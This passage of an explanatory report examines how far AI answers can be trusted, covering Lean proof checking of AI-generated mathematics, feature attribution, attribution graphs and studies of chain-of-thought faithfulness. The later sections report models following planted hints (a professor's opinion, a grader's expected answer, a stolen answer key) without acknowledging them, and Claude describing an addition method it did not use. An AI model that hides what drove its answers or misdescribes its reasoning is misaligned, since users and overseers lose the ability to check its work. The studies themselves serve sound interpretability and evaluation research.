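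Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on a different false premise. They gave it a flawed proof that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to rewrite that argument as a proof a computer could check. The theorem is true, because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but the proof used the factors (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². These are wrong, since they give −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. Astra returned a correct proof with the correct factors. The conclusion still held, but the proof was no longer the user's argument. One exchange can't show how often this happens.

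Rewording questions has a smaller effect. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. The models' rankings stayed much the same, but their scores fell. A published score therefore probably slightly overstates how well a model will do for users, since they don't phrase their questions as the benchmark does.

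### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a user can sometimes check a model's work by machine, without having to trust the model. For example, a model might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as 2*k* and 2*m*, where *k* and *m* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is also twice a whole number. A formal proof breaks such an argument into steps so basic that a program can verify each one.

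Many mathematicians now write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes the correspondence between logic and programming that Lean uses. A mathematical statement corresponds to a type, which specifies what kind of thing a program produces, and a proof corresponds to a program of that type. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the program has the right type and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

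The kernel of a proof assistant checks only the finished proof, so the result does not depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote it, or whether the model found it by insight or by trying thousands of dead ends. This makes formal checking an unusually strong ground for trust, even when no one can explain the model or tell whether its reasoning trace was faithful.

Until recently, formalising proofs was too laborious for most purposes, because experts had to translate each one into code by hand. Models can now do much of this work, a process researchers call autoformalisation. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code. By November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a start-up, formalised the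 classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but they show that human mathematicians' written proofs contain errors too.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematics problems, a large test of how much it matters to check a model's reasoning. An unreleased model had produced most of the material. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company also warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

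Quanta reports that about a third of the results have been checked, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure of about 42 per cent of the main results. On either count, readers have to rely on the written argument for most results.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the true share with errors is probably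 higher, since few people can have read many of the manuscripts closely by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but Infobae reports that he is concerned about the more than half that have not been checked in Lean.

The collection is also selective, since OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 open problems and the 372 groups of results correspond to about 9 per cent of them. The model's reliability depends heavily on whether it admitted defeat on the others or wrote confident proofs that turned out to be wrong. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

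### What a checked proof leaves open

According to Lee (2026) in *(auto)formalization, but why*, a successful check establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions of the proof. People still have to judge whether that statement is the one they care about. For instance, Lean defines division by zero to give zero, which is convenient for programming. It will therefore accept a proof that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, though in ordinary mathematics no number does. The proof is valid, but the formal statement means something different from what a reader would assume.

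The risk that a formal proof proves the wrong statement depends on how hard the intended statement is to formalise. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. No person can read that much code, but the hypothesis takes only a line or two to state once Lean has a definition of the function it concerns. Specialists can therefore check the statement and leave the proof to Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

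OpenAI's work on Yang-Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, is a harder case. In October the company claimed to have proved that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. After the physicists reviewing the 1,147-page manuscript released it, Woit objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that they had mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with the claims in the text. He rejects others' claim that the material solves half of the prize problem. If he is right, the theorem Lean confirmed is not the one reported in the news.

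Checking the code doesn't show that the accompanying prose is correct either. Bastounis and colleagues explain why by describing a loop in which a model receives a formal statement and a written proof, drafts Lean code, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in the loop tests whether the code still follows the written proof. If that proof contains an error, the model can get its code accepted only by finding a different argument, as Astra did with the wrong factors.

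Bastounis and two colleagues found mismatches between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the corresponding Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, which makes the Lean result weaker. The researchers say the Lean code can't show that the written proof is right, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

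This is acceptable for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but one who wants to learn why it is true, or to reuse a lemma from the paper, may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. Similarly, Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but described a different method from the one it had used.

The checker is a smaller worry. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written independent versions of its kernel, the part that checks proofs, in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", so a careful reviewer searches the code for that word and for extra axioms. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the Lean community ran the Navier-Stokes proof through checkers they had built themselves and that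 it passed.

Formal checking also does not make a proof readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". The reply is weak evidence because it is unchecked output from another language model, but a lay user seeking a second opinion would probably have asked a model too.

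Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no formal version that a program could check. A program can test code and recompute a sum, but no proof checker can confirm that a rash is harmless or that a landlord must return a deposit. Even if someone wrote the tenancy rules in a formal language and proved what follows from them, a court would still have to decide whether a carpet stain was ordinary wear.

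## Tracing an answer to the prompt and to the model's internal computation

Researchers trace a language model's answer to its causes in two main ways. Feature attribution scores each part of the prompt by how much it contributed to the answer. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside the network and tries to describe them in terms people can understand. Atakishiyev and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining a model through its individual outputs from explaining it through its inner workings.

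Both approaches analyze the model's calculations rather than what the model writes about itself, so they avoid fluent but false self-explanations. Their results can still mislead people in other ways.

### Scoring words by removing them

The most direct attribution method is to delete one token from the prompt, or replace it with a blank, and run the model again to measure how much the probability of the original answer changes.

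Suppose a model reads the two-word film review "not good" and estimates the probability that it is positive (the numbers are invented):

| Words the model sees | Probability that the review is positive |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

Removing "not" would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so deletion gives "not" a score of −0.8. Removing "good" would raise it from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets −0.3. Each score is correct for removing that word alone, but the scores add up to −1.1, while the two words together lowered the probability by only 0.4.

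Shapley values remove this double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to text, the method adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes that each word makes:

- "not" changes the probability by −0.1 when it comes first (0.5 to 0.4) and by −0.8 when it comes second (0.9 to 0.1), which averages −0.45;
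- "good" changes it by +0.4 when it comes first (0.5 to 0.9) and by −0.3 when it comes second (0.4 to 0.1), which averages +0.05.

Sun gives the general formula for the Shapley value *φᵢ* of a token *i*:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *F* is the set of all tokens, and the sum runs over every group *S* of tokens that doesn't contain *i*. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before *i*, which is always one half when *F* has two tokens. The second bracket is the change in the model's output when *i* is added to *S*.

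The two Shapley values add up to −0.4, which is the fall from 0.5 to 0.1. On its own, "good" raises the probability by 0.4, but a reader who sees its score of 0.05 would probably conclude that the word hardly matters. If the separate effects of the two words simply added up, "not good" would score 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. It scores 0.1, so combining the words takes away a further 0.7. The formula splits this loss equally, giving "not" −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 and "good" 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. A reader can't work out from these two totals that "not" reverses "good", which is the most important fact about the phrase.

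Some methods deal with this by scoring pairs of tokens or phrases. That leaves more scores to read, since a prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs.

### Cheaper methods, and why they disagree

Deletion needs one extra run of the model for each token. An exact Shapley calculation needs a run for every possible group of tokens, or 2ⁿ runs for *n* tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens needs about a million runs, and a prompt of 100 needs about 10³⁰. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of groups. Even so, the method took so much computation that Sun used only 4,000 examples from each part of the datasets, with models that are tiny by current standards.

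Gradient methods need much less computation. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens.

The gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can miss the effect of a large one. For example, if an output equals the input *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, even though moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Integrated Gradients, a popular method, corrects for this by moving from a neutral baseline to the real input in small steps, averaging the gradient along the way, and multiplying the average by the distance travelled. In this example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which matches the rise in output.

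With text, the baseline is often a row of padding tokens, which carry no meaning. A point halfway between padding and "good" doesn't correspond to any word, so the score depends partly on how the model handles inputs it never normally receives.

The approach that takes the least compute is to read the attention weights, which record how strongly the model drew on each position. But a model can attend to a token without the token's content affecting the answer.

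These methods measure different things, so they can give different results even when each is applied correctly. Deletion gives "good" a score of −0.3, while the Shapley calculation gives it +0.05. A user who saw only one set of highlights could not tell that another method reverses the sign.

### Answers longer than a word

The film example has a single output, but a chatbot's answer has a separate probability for every token. Scoring the effect of each prompt token on each answer token gives 100,000 scores for a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer. Each answer token also depends on the earlier ones, which adds thousands more scores.

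Software can give each prompt token one score by measuring how much deleting it lowers the probability of the whole original answer. But a patient who reads "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine" mainly wants to know what led to the "not", and a score for the whole sentence mixes the deletion's effect on that token with its effects on "take" and "with".

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by using short answers and scoring only the first token. That works for many questions, but it would explain the "New" in "New York" without explaining why the answer wasn't New Orleans. For longer text, they suggest splitting the answer into sentences and matching each one to the passages that support it. They also describe ContextCite, an existing method that removes whole sentences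 from a source and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. Sentences are easier to read than scattered words, but a sentence-level score can't show which word mattered.

In reasoning models, the final answer comes after a long trace, so its immediate causes may lie mostly in the trace rather than in the user's words. Sun and colleagues propose calculating scores for each step of the trace, which would show where a detail from the prompt first had an effect.

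### What attribution scores cannot tell a user

Someone who asks which words in a prompt mattered usually wants to know what would happen if those words changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular attribution methods can't reliably answer this question.

The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, have both properties.

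A second invented model of film reviews shows the difficulty:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| no words | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" alone | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| "good" alone | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Shapley value of "good" | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two models give "not good" the same probability and the same Shapley values. If "not" were removed, the first model would give a probability of 0.9, a confident positive, but the second would give 0.55, close to chance. A user can't tell from the Shapley values which of these would happen.

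Bilodeau and colleagues show that this problem is general. For any complete and linear attribution method, and any reasonably rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks, infinitely many pairs of models share an attribution but behave quite differently near the input. The researchers treat the user as running a statistical test, for example to decide whether raising a credit score would improve an applicant's prediction. They measure the test's worst-case performance, both at detecting an effect that exists and at ruling out one that doesn't. In general, a user who relies on these attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

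A score of zero is also easy to misread. If "good" alone had scored 0.8 in the first model, the word's Shapley value would be zero, because its contributions of +0.3 and −0.3 would cancel. But removing "good" from "not good" would still raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that some eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion might be true, but it doesn't follow from the scores.

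Completeness causes this difficulty because it requires the scores to account for the entire difference in output between the input and a baseline. The baseline may be very unlike the input, so the scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input. A plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, can be more reliable for questions about very small changes to the input.

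The theorems describe what can go wrong but not how often it does. The proofs deal with inputs that vary continuously, although the researchers say a similar proof would work for inputs with more than a few separate values. They also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, but these contained tables and images, not text. These results don't show that every highlight is meaningless. The researchers advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, one can learn what the model does without the word "not" by deleting it from the prompt and running the model again.

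### Testing highlights when the cause is known

One chapter of Sun's thesis tests how well highlights work on language models, comparing highlights of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Two small models, BERT and BART, each did two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether evidence supports a claim. Sun produced each kind of highlight with three methods (Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients), which gives 12 comparisons across the models and tasks.

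Two of the tests measured faithfulness, or whether the highlighted tokens drove the prediction. If they did, removing them should change the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. Single tokens did best on the removal test in seven of the 12 comparisons, while pairs of phrases did best on the preservation test in seven. No attribution method was best throughout. On the removal test, attention gave the best single-token highlights for BERT, and Shapley values gave the best for BART.

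Another test compared the highlights with the words that human annotators had marked as important. Single-token highlights often matched those words less well than randomly chosen tokens. Pairs of phrases matched better, but they did worse on the removal test because they included extra words that made them readable without affecting the prediction. So a product designer who chose the highlights that users found most sensible could end up with less faithful ones.

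In these tests, removing words produces strange inputs, and nobody knows the true cause of the prediction. To get around these problems, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. For example, a model that normally places Newport County football club in Newport was given a passage claiming that the club's headquarters were in Ankara. If the model answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and good highlights should show that.

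Researchers tested deletion, Integrated Gradients, attention and a new method called MechLight on four datasets, using five models of up to seven billion weights. They measured how much each method's five highest scores reduced uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory, with 100 per cent meaning that no uncertainty remained. Deletion typically reduced it by about 20 per cent, MechLight by about 17 per cent, and Integrated Gradients and attention by about 9 per cent each.

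This is a poor result for two very common methods, and it is more worrying because both had scored well on the usual faithfulness tests. Integrated Gradients also often ranked the answer word among the top three tokens when the model had copied it from the passage. A user who saw "Ankara" highlighted would reasonably think it was the source of the answer, but the scores gave little indication of whether the model had used the passage at all.

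Longer passages made every method less accurate. With two competing passages, deletion and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one. The biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so they came largely from position rather than content. Some of this may reflect how the models use long prompts, but methods with opposite biases can't both be accurate for the same model.

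Sun and colleagues also looked at 50 failures from each dataset. In these, the model had copied its answer from the passage, but the answer was not among the top five tokens. In short passages, the highlights often fell on punctuation or on words such as "The". In long ones, they often fell on names near the answer. Sometimes they fell on "What" or "Who" in the question, which doesn't show where the answer came from.

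The models in this experiment were small, and their answers were only a word or two long. Larger models may behave differently, but longer prompts and answers would probably make accurate highlighting harder.

MechLight did best overall. Unlike the others, it singles out one attention head, which is one of the many separate units that make up attention in a transformer. It finds the head that most favours the chosen answer over its rival, then highlights the tokens that head attended to. This requires having the rival answer, such as "Newport", in advance, which is easy in an experiment but often impossible for an open question.

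### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to study a network's computation is to find out what each neuron does. A neuron is a unit in the network that computes one number from many others. If one neuron were active only for Texas and another only for capital cities, researchers could follow the computation almost directly.

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives one likely reason as superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

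For example, suppose a network has to represent three concepts, cats, contracts and rain, with only two neurons. It could represent cats by the values (1, 0), contracts by (−0.5, 0.87) and rain by (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph, these are three arrows 120 degrees apart, so the concepts are easy to distinguish as long as they rarely occur together. But the first neuron's value changes for all three concepts, so a researcher who studied it alone would find no single meaning.

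To recover the concepts, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. Its job is to reproduce the outputs of the original model's neurons using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. (These are different from the "features" in feature attribution, which are parts of the input.) Training minimises

reconstruction error + *λ* × sparsity penalty,

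where the reconstruction error is the squared difference between the transcoder's outputs and the original ones, and the penalty grows as more features become active. A larger *λ* leaves fewer active features for people to examine but makes the copy less accurate.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about a hundred are typically active at each token. The researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it. If those passages all concern Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature. The label is a human judgement, and it can miss details or be wrong.

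The copy is also imperfect. The researchers measured this on a small 18-layer model by replacing its neurons with the features. With the largest transcoder, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the match on ordinary text may be better. Still, the copy differs often enough that claims about the original based on it need further checks.

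### Linking features in an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another and the final token on a particular prompt. To build one, researchers add a correction for whatever the transcoder misses on that prompt and take the attention patterns directly from the original model. These steps guarantee that the combined system gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two systems work in the same way.

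The strength of each link in the graph is the activity of the first feature multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 2, the total input to "say Austin" is 5. These numbers are invented, but real links add up in the same way, so a researcher can see where a feature's activity came from.

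Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Software removes the weakest parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. Often hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links still remain, so the researchers group related features by hand into a diagram that fits on a page.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its answer to the question about Dallas. To test the two-step route that the graph suggested, from Dallas through Texas to Austin, they intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made it name the capitals of other states, while suppressing the "say a capital" features made it produce words that weren't capitals. They also found a shortcut alongside this route,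 so the model seems to have partly reasoned its way to "Austin" and partly remembered it.

The same method suggested that the model had chosen a possible rhyme before writing a line of poetry, which the poem's text does not reveal. The researchers gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing those features and activating one for "green" changed the probabilities for the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

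The researchers chose these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so someone who picked a prompt and asked for an explanation would usually not get a satisfying one. The estimate rests on the researchers' own judgement of what is satisfying, so it is not an accuracy rate.

One known gap is that the graph shows what information attention moved between positions, but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any effect in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affected the attention patterns, which the method treats as given.

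The tests on the original model are the strongest evidence for a graph, but they need careful interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their method of making changes guarantees some of the predicted effects inside the network. Changes in the model's output are more convincing because the method doesn't guarantee them.

### How Claude adds two numbers

The clearest case of a model misdescribing its own method is the sum 36 + 59. Claude's explanation was that it carried the 1, but the researchers had traced two paths in its computation, one for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit.

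The path for the last digit works like a lookup table, according to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, a blog review of the study. When the model adds numbers ending in 6 and 9, a feature activates that promotes outputs ending in 5. The model has in effect memorised that these sums end in 5.

The rough estimate makes carrying unnecessary. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95. The other path therefore needs no information about the tens.

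Feature attribution could not have revealed this. Removing "36" or "59" would make "95" less likely whether the model used two parallel paths or the method taught in school, so the highlights would be much the same in either case. Asking Claude didn't reveal it either, so the researchers had to look at the steps between the input and the output.

The difference between Claude's description and its internal computation matters more for predicting mistakes than for this sum, where it hardly matters if the answer is right. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, while a model that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size could answer 85 or 105. A user who believed Claude's description would expect the wrong kinds of error, and on a harder problem might check the wrong step.

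The result comes from one small model that Anthropic released in 2024, and it doesn't show how often models misdescribe their methods. Researchers have studied that question more widely by changing prompts and reasoning traces and checking how this affects the answers.

### Translating activations into sentences

An attribution graph takes a specialist a long time to read. A newer approach translates a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, directly into sentences. In one version, researchers train a second language model to take the activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. Someone could give it the activations from the middle of the Dallas computation, ask which state they represent, and get the answer "Texas".

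The sentence is much easier to understand than a graph, but the translator that wrote it is another language model, which might be wrong and still sound convincing. It might also be right for the wrong reason, because activations usually carry traces of the words in the prompt. The translator could detect "Dallas" and supply "Texas" from its own knowledge, even if the first model never represented the state.

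Researchers can check a translation by changing the activations. If they repeat the swap of Texas for California, an accurate translator should also switch to "California". A translator that still outputs "Texas" is probably inferring the state from the word "Dallas".

Researchers can also train a model to act on a secret word that never appears in the prompt, then check whether the translator finds it. This is a cleaner test because the translator couldn't guess the word and the researchers know the correct answer. However, a translator that finds a planted secret may still miss what a model has learned by itself.

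Researchers can also train a third network to reconstruct the original activations from the sentence alone. If the reconstruction is poor, the sentence has left out much of what the activations contained. An accurate reconstruction means the sentence carries most of the information, but people may still misread it, because two networks trained together could come to use an ordinary word in a private sense. Researchers would still need to intervene on the first model to find out whether the plain meaning of the sentence predicts the model's behavior.

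### What developers and lay users can do with the results

Most of these methods require access to the model's internals. Developers can inspect gradients, attention weights and features, as can anyone with the equipment to run an open-weight model, but people using an ordinary chat product cannot. Deletion is the exception, because it only requires changing the prompt and reading the answer.

| Method | What a developer can do with it | What a lay user can do with it |
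|---|---|---|
| deletion | test whether an irrelevant detail affects answers | edit the prompt and ask again |
| Shapley values and gradients | get a rough list of tokens worth testing | use highlights as places to start checking |
| attribution graphs | form an idea about a mechanism and test it by intervention | read a specialist's account of a few cases |
| translated activations | search for information missing from the answer | little, unless someone has checked the translation |

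A developer doesn't need an explanation of every answer. Suppose a bank finds that its model gives worse advice to customers who mention a certain postcode. Deleting the postcode from thousands of prompts can confirm the effect. A graph might then show whether the model links the postcode to income or to ethnicity, which would affect how the bank should fix the problem. Even if the graph is informative only a quarter of the time, the bank can try several prompts and test what it finds. Training a transcoder takes a lot of money and effort, but the developer can reuse it in later investigations.

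A tool that usually gives no insight is of little use to a lay user, who has only one question and one answer to examine. Some researchers think users don't need to look inside the network to decide whether to trust it in practice, because they can question the model instead.

A user can do a simple deletion test to check whether a detail in the prompt affects the answer. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord must return her deposit, and suspects that the model is favoring her because she mentioned being a student. Asking once each way could mislead her, so she can ask ten times with that detail and ten times without it, using a new chat each time to keep earlier answers from affecting later ones. If the model says yes nine times with the detail and eight times without it, the difference could easily be chance. If it says yes nine times with the detail and only twice without it, the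 detail almost certainly matters.

This test would show her what affects the answer, but not what the law requires. If her student status changes the answer, she still has to find out whether it should. A highlight has the same limitation. In the football club experiment, an accurate highlight would have pointed to the false sentence about Ankara. That would help a reader who then checked the sentence, but mislead one who took the highlight as proof that the answer had a source.

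## The model's own account: reasoning traces and stated reasons

Few people will test an answer by editing the prompt and asking twenty times. It is much easier to ask the model "why?" or to read its reasoning trace, if the product shows one. Of the two, only the trace can have influenced the answer, because the model writes its reply to "why?" afterwards.

Researchers can therefore test a trace by changing it. If a trace about the tenant's deposit includes the sentence "The lease does not require professional cleaning", they can remove that sentence before the model answers and see whether the answer changes. Removing the same sentence from a post-hoc explanation would not change the answer, even if the explanation were accurate, so post-hoc explanations need other tests.

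A trace can influence the answer and still be incomplete. The tenant's mention of being a student could make the model more likely to answer "yes" without appearing in the trace.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they add a known cause and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasoning. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed authority. These features changed the models' answers but rarely appeared in their step-by-step reasoning.

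Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to newer models trained to reason, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

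Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions from the same two sources. Each model answered each question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Young counted the hint as having influenced the answer only if the model switched to the option it pointed to. For example, if the hint said that a Stanford professor favoured C, a switch from B to C counted, but a switch from B to D didn't, and neither did an answer that had been C from the start.

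Five of the six hints consisted of added text. They moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that included them. Claude Sonnet 4 then read each of those traces and judged whether the model had given the hint as a reason for its answer:

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Answers that followed the hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| consistency | the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
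| sycophancy | a Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| metadata | a data tag lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| grader | the automatic marking system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| unethical | someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the traces acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B each have 32 billion weights, but their rates were 81.0 and 56.3 per cent.

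The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most like everyday conversation. Users often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or what it told them last week, but they seldom give it a stolen answer key.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in Young's study was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an update to the model. Neither rate measures how often DeepSeek-R1 discloses its reasons in general.

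All the hints in Young's study also pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints on logic puzzles 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If that pattern is common, tests with misleading hints make traces look more complete than they are in ordinary use, because most of what users put in a prompt is meant to help.

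If a model fails the hint test, its reasoning trace has certainly omitted something that influenced its answer. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the trace is complete, because a trace that mentions the hint may still omit every other influence.

### What drops out before the final answer

Most users see only the final answer, and it leaves out much of what the trace contains. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and answers of the same 12 models separately for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Among 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint to a wrong answer, the words appeared:

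- in both the trace and the answer in 32.4 per cent of cases;
- only in the trace in 55.4 per cent;
- only in the answer in 0.5 per cent;
- in neither in 11.8 per cent.

A reader would have found a sign of the hint in about a third of the answers, but in almost nine out of ten traces. The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. When Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in a trace, it usually mentioned it in the answer too.

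Searching for words is a crude method. Some of the search terms, including "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", could easily appear by chance in a trace thousands of tokens long, which would exaggerate the difference between traces and answers. A model can also refer to the hint in words that aren't on the list. But chance matches can hardly explain why "professor" or "unauthorized" would appear in a trace but not in the answer.

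Young suspects that the omission comes from training, not deliberate deception. If developers reward only correct final answers, training does nothing to make a model include everything from the trace in its answer. Whatever the cause, a polished list of reasons in a final answer is a poor guide to what the trace contained.

### One set of traces, three rates

Even with the traces in hand, researchers have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Compare two invented traces that both end in C, the professor's choice:

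- "The professor says C. Let me check. Option C fits the definition, so C is correct."
- "I would have said B, but the professor is an expert, so I'll go with C."

Both traces mention the professor, but only the second gives the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. If the model would have chosen B without the hint, the first trace misrepresents why the model chose C.

Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. A program that looked for set phrases counted 74.4 per cent as faithful. A second method accepted every trace with such a phrase and gave the rest to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6 per cent. The third method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason, and gave the 69.7 per cent reported above.

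The choice of method matters most for the professor hint. The panel method accepted 97.3 per cent of those traces and Sonnet accepted 53.9 per cent. They gave the same verdict on 56.5 per cent, which sounds like modest agreement until one works out how often they would agree by chance. Two judges who accepted traces at random at those rates would both accept 0.973 × 0.539 of them and both reject 0.027 × 0.461, which adds up to 53.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

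*κ* = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two methods' agreement on whether a model admitted following the professor was close to chance.

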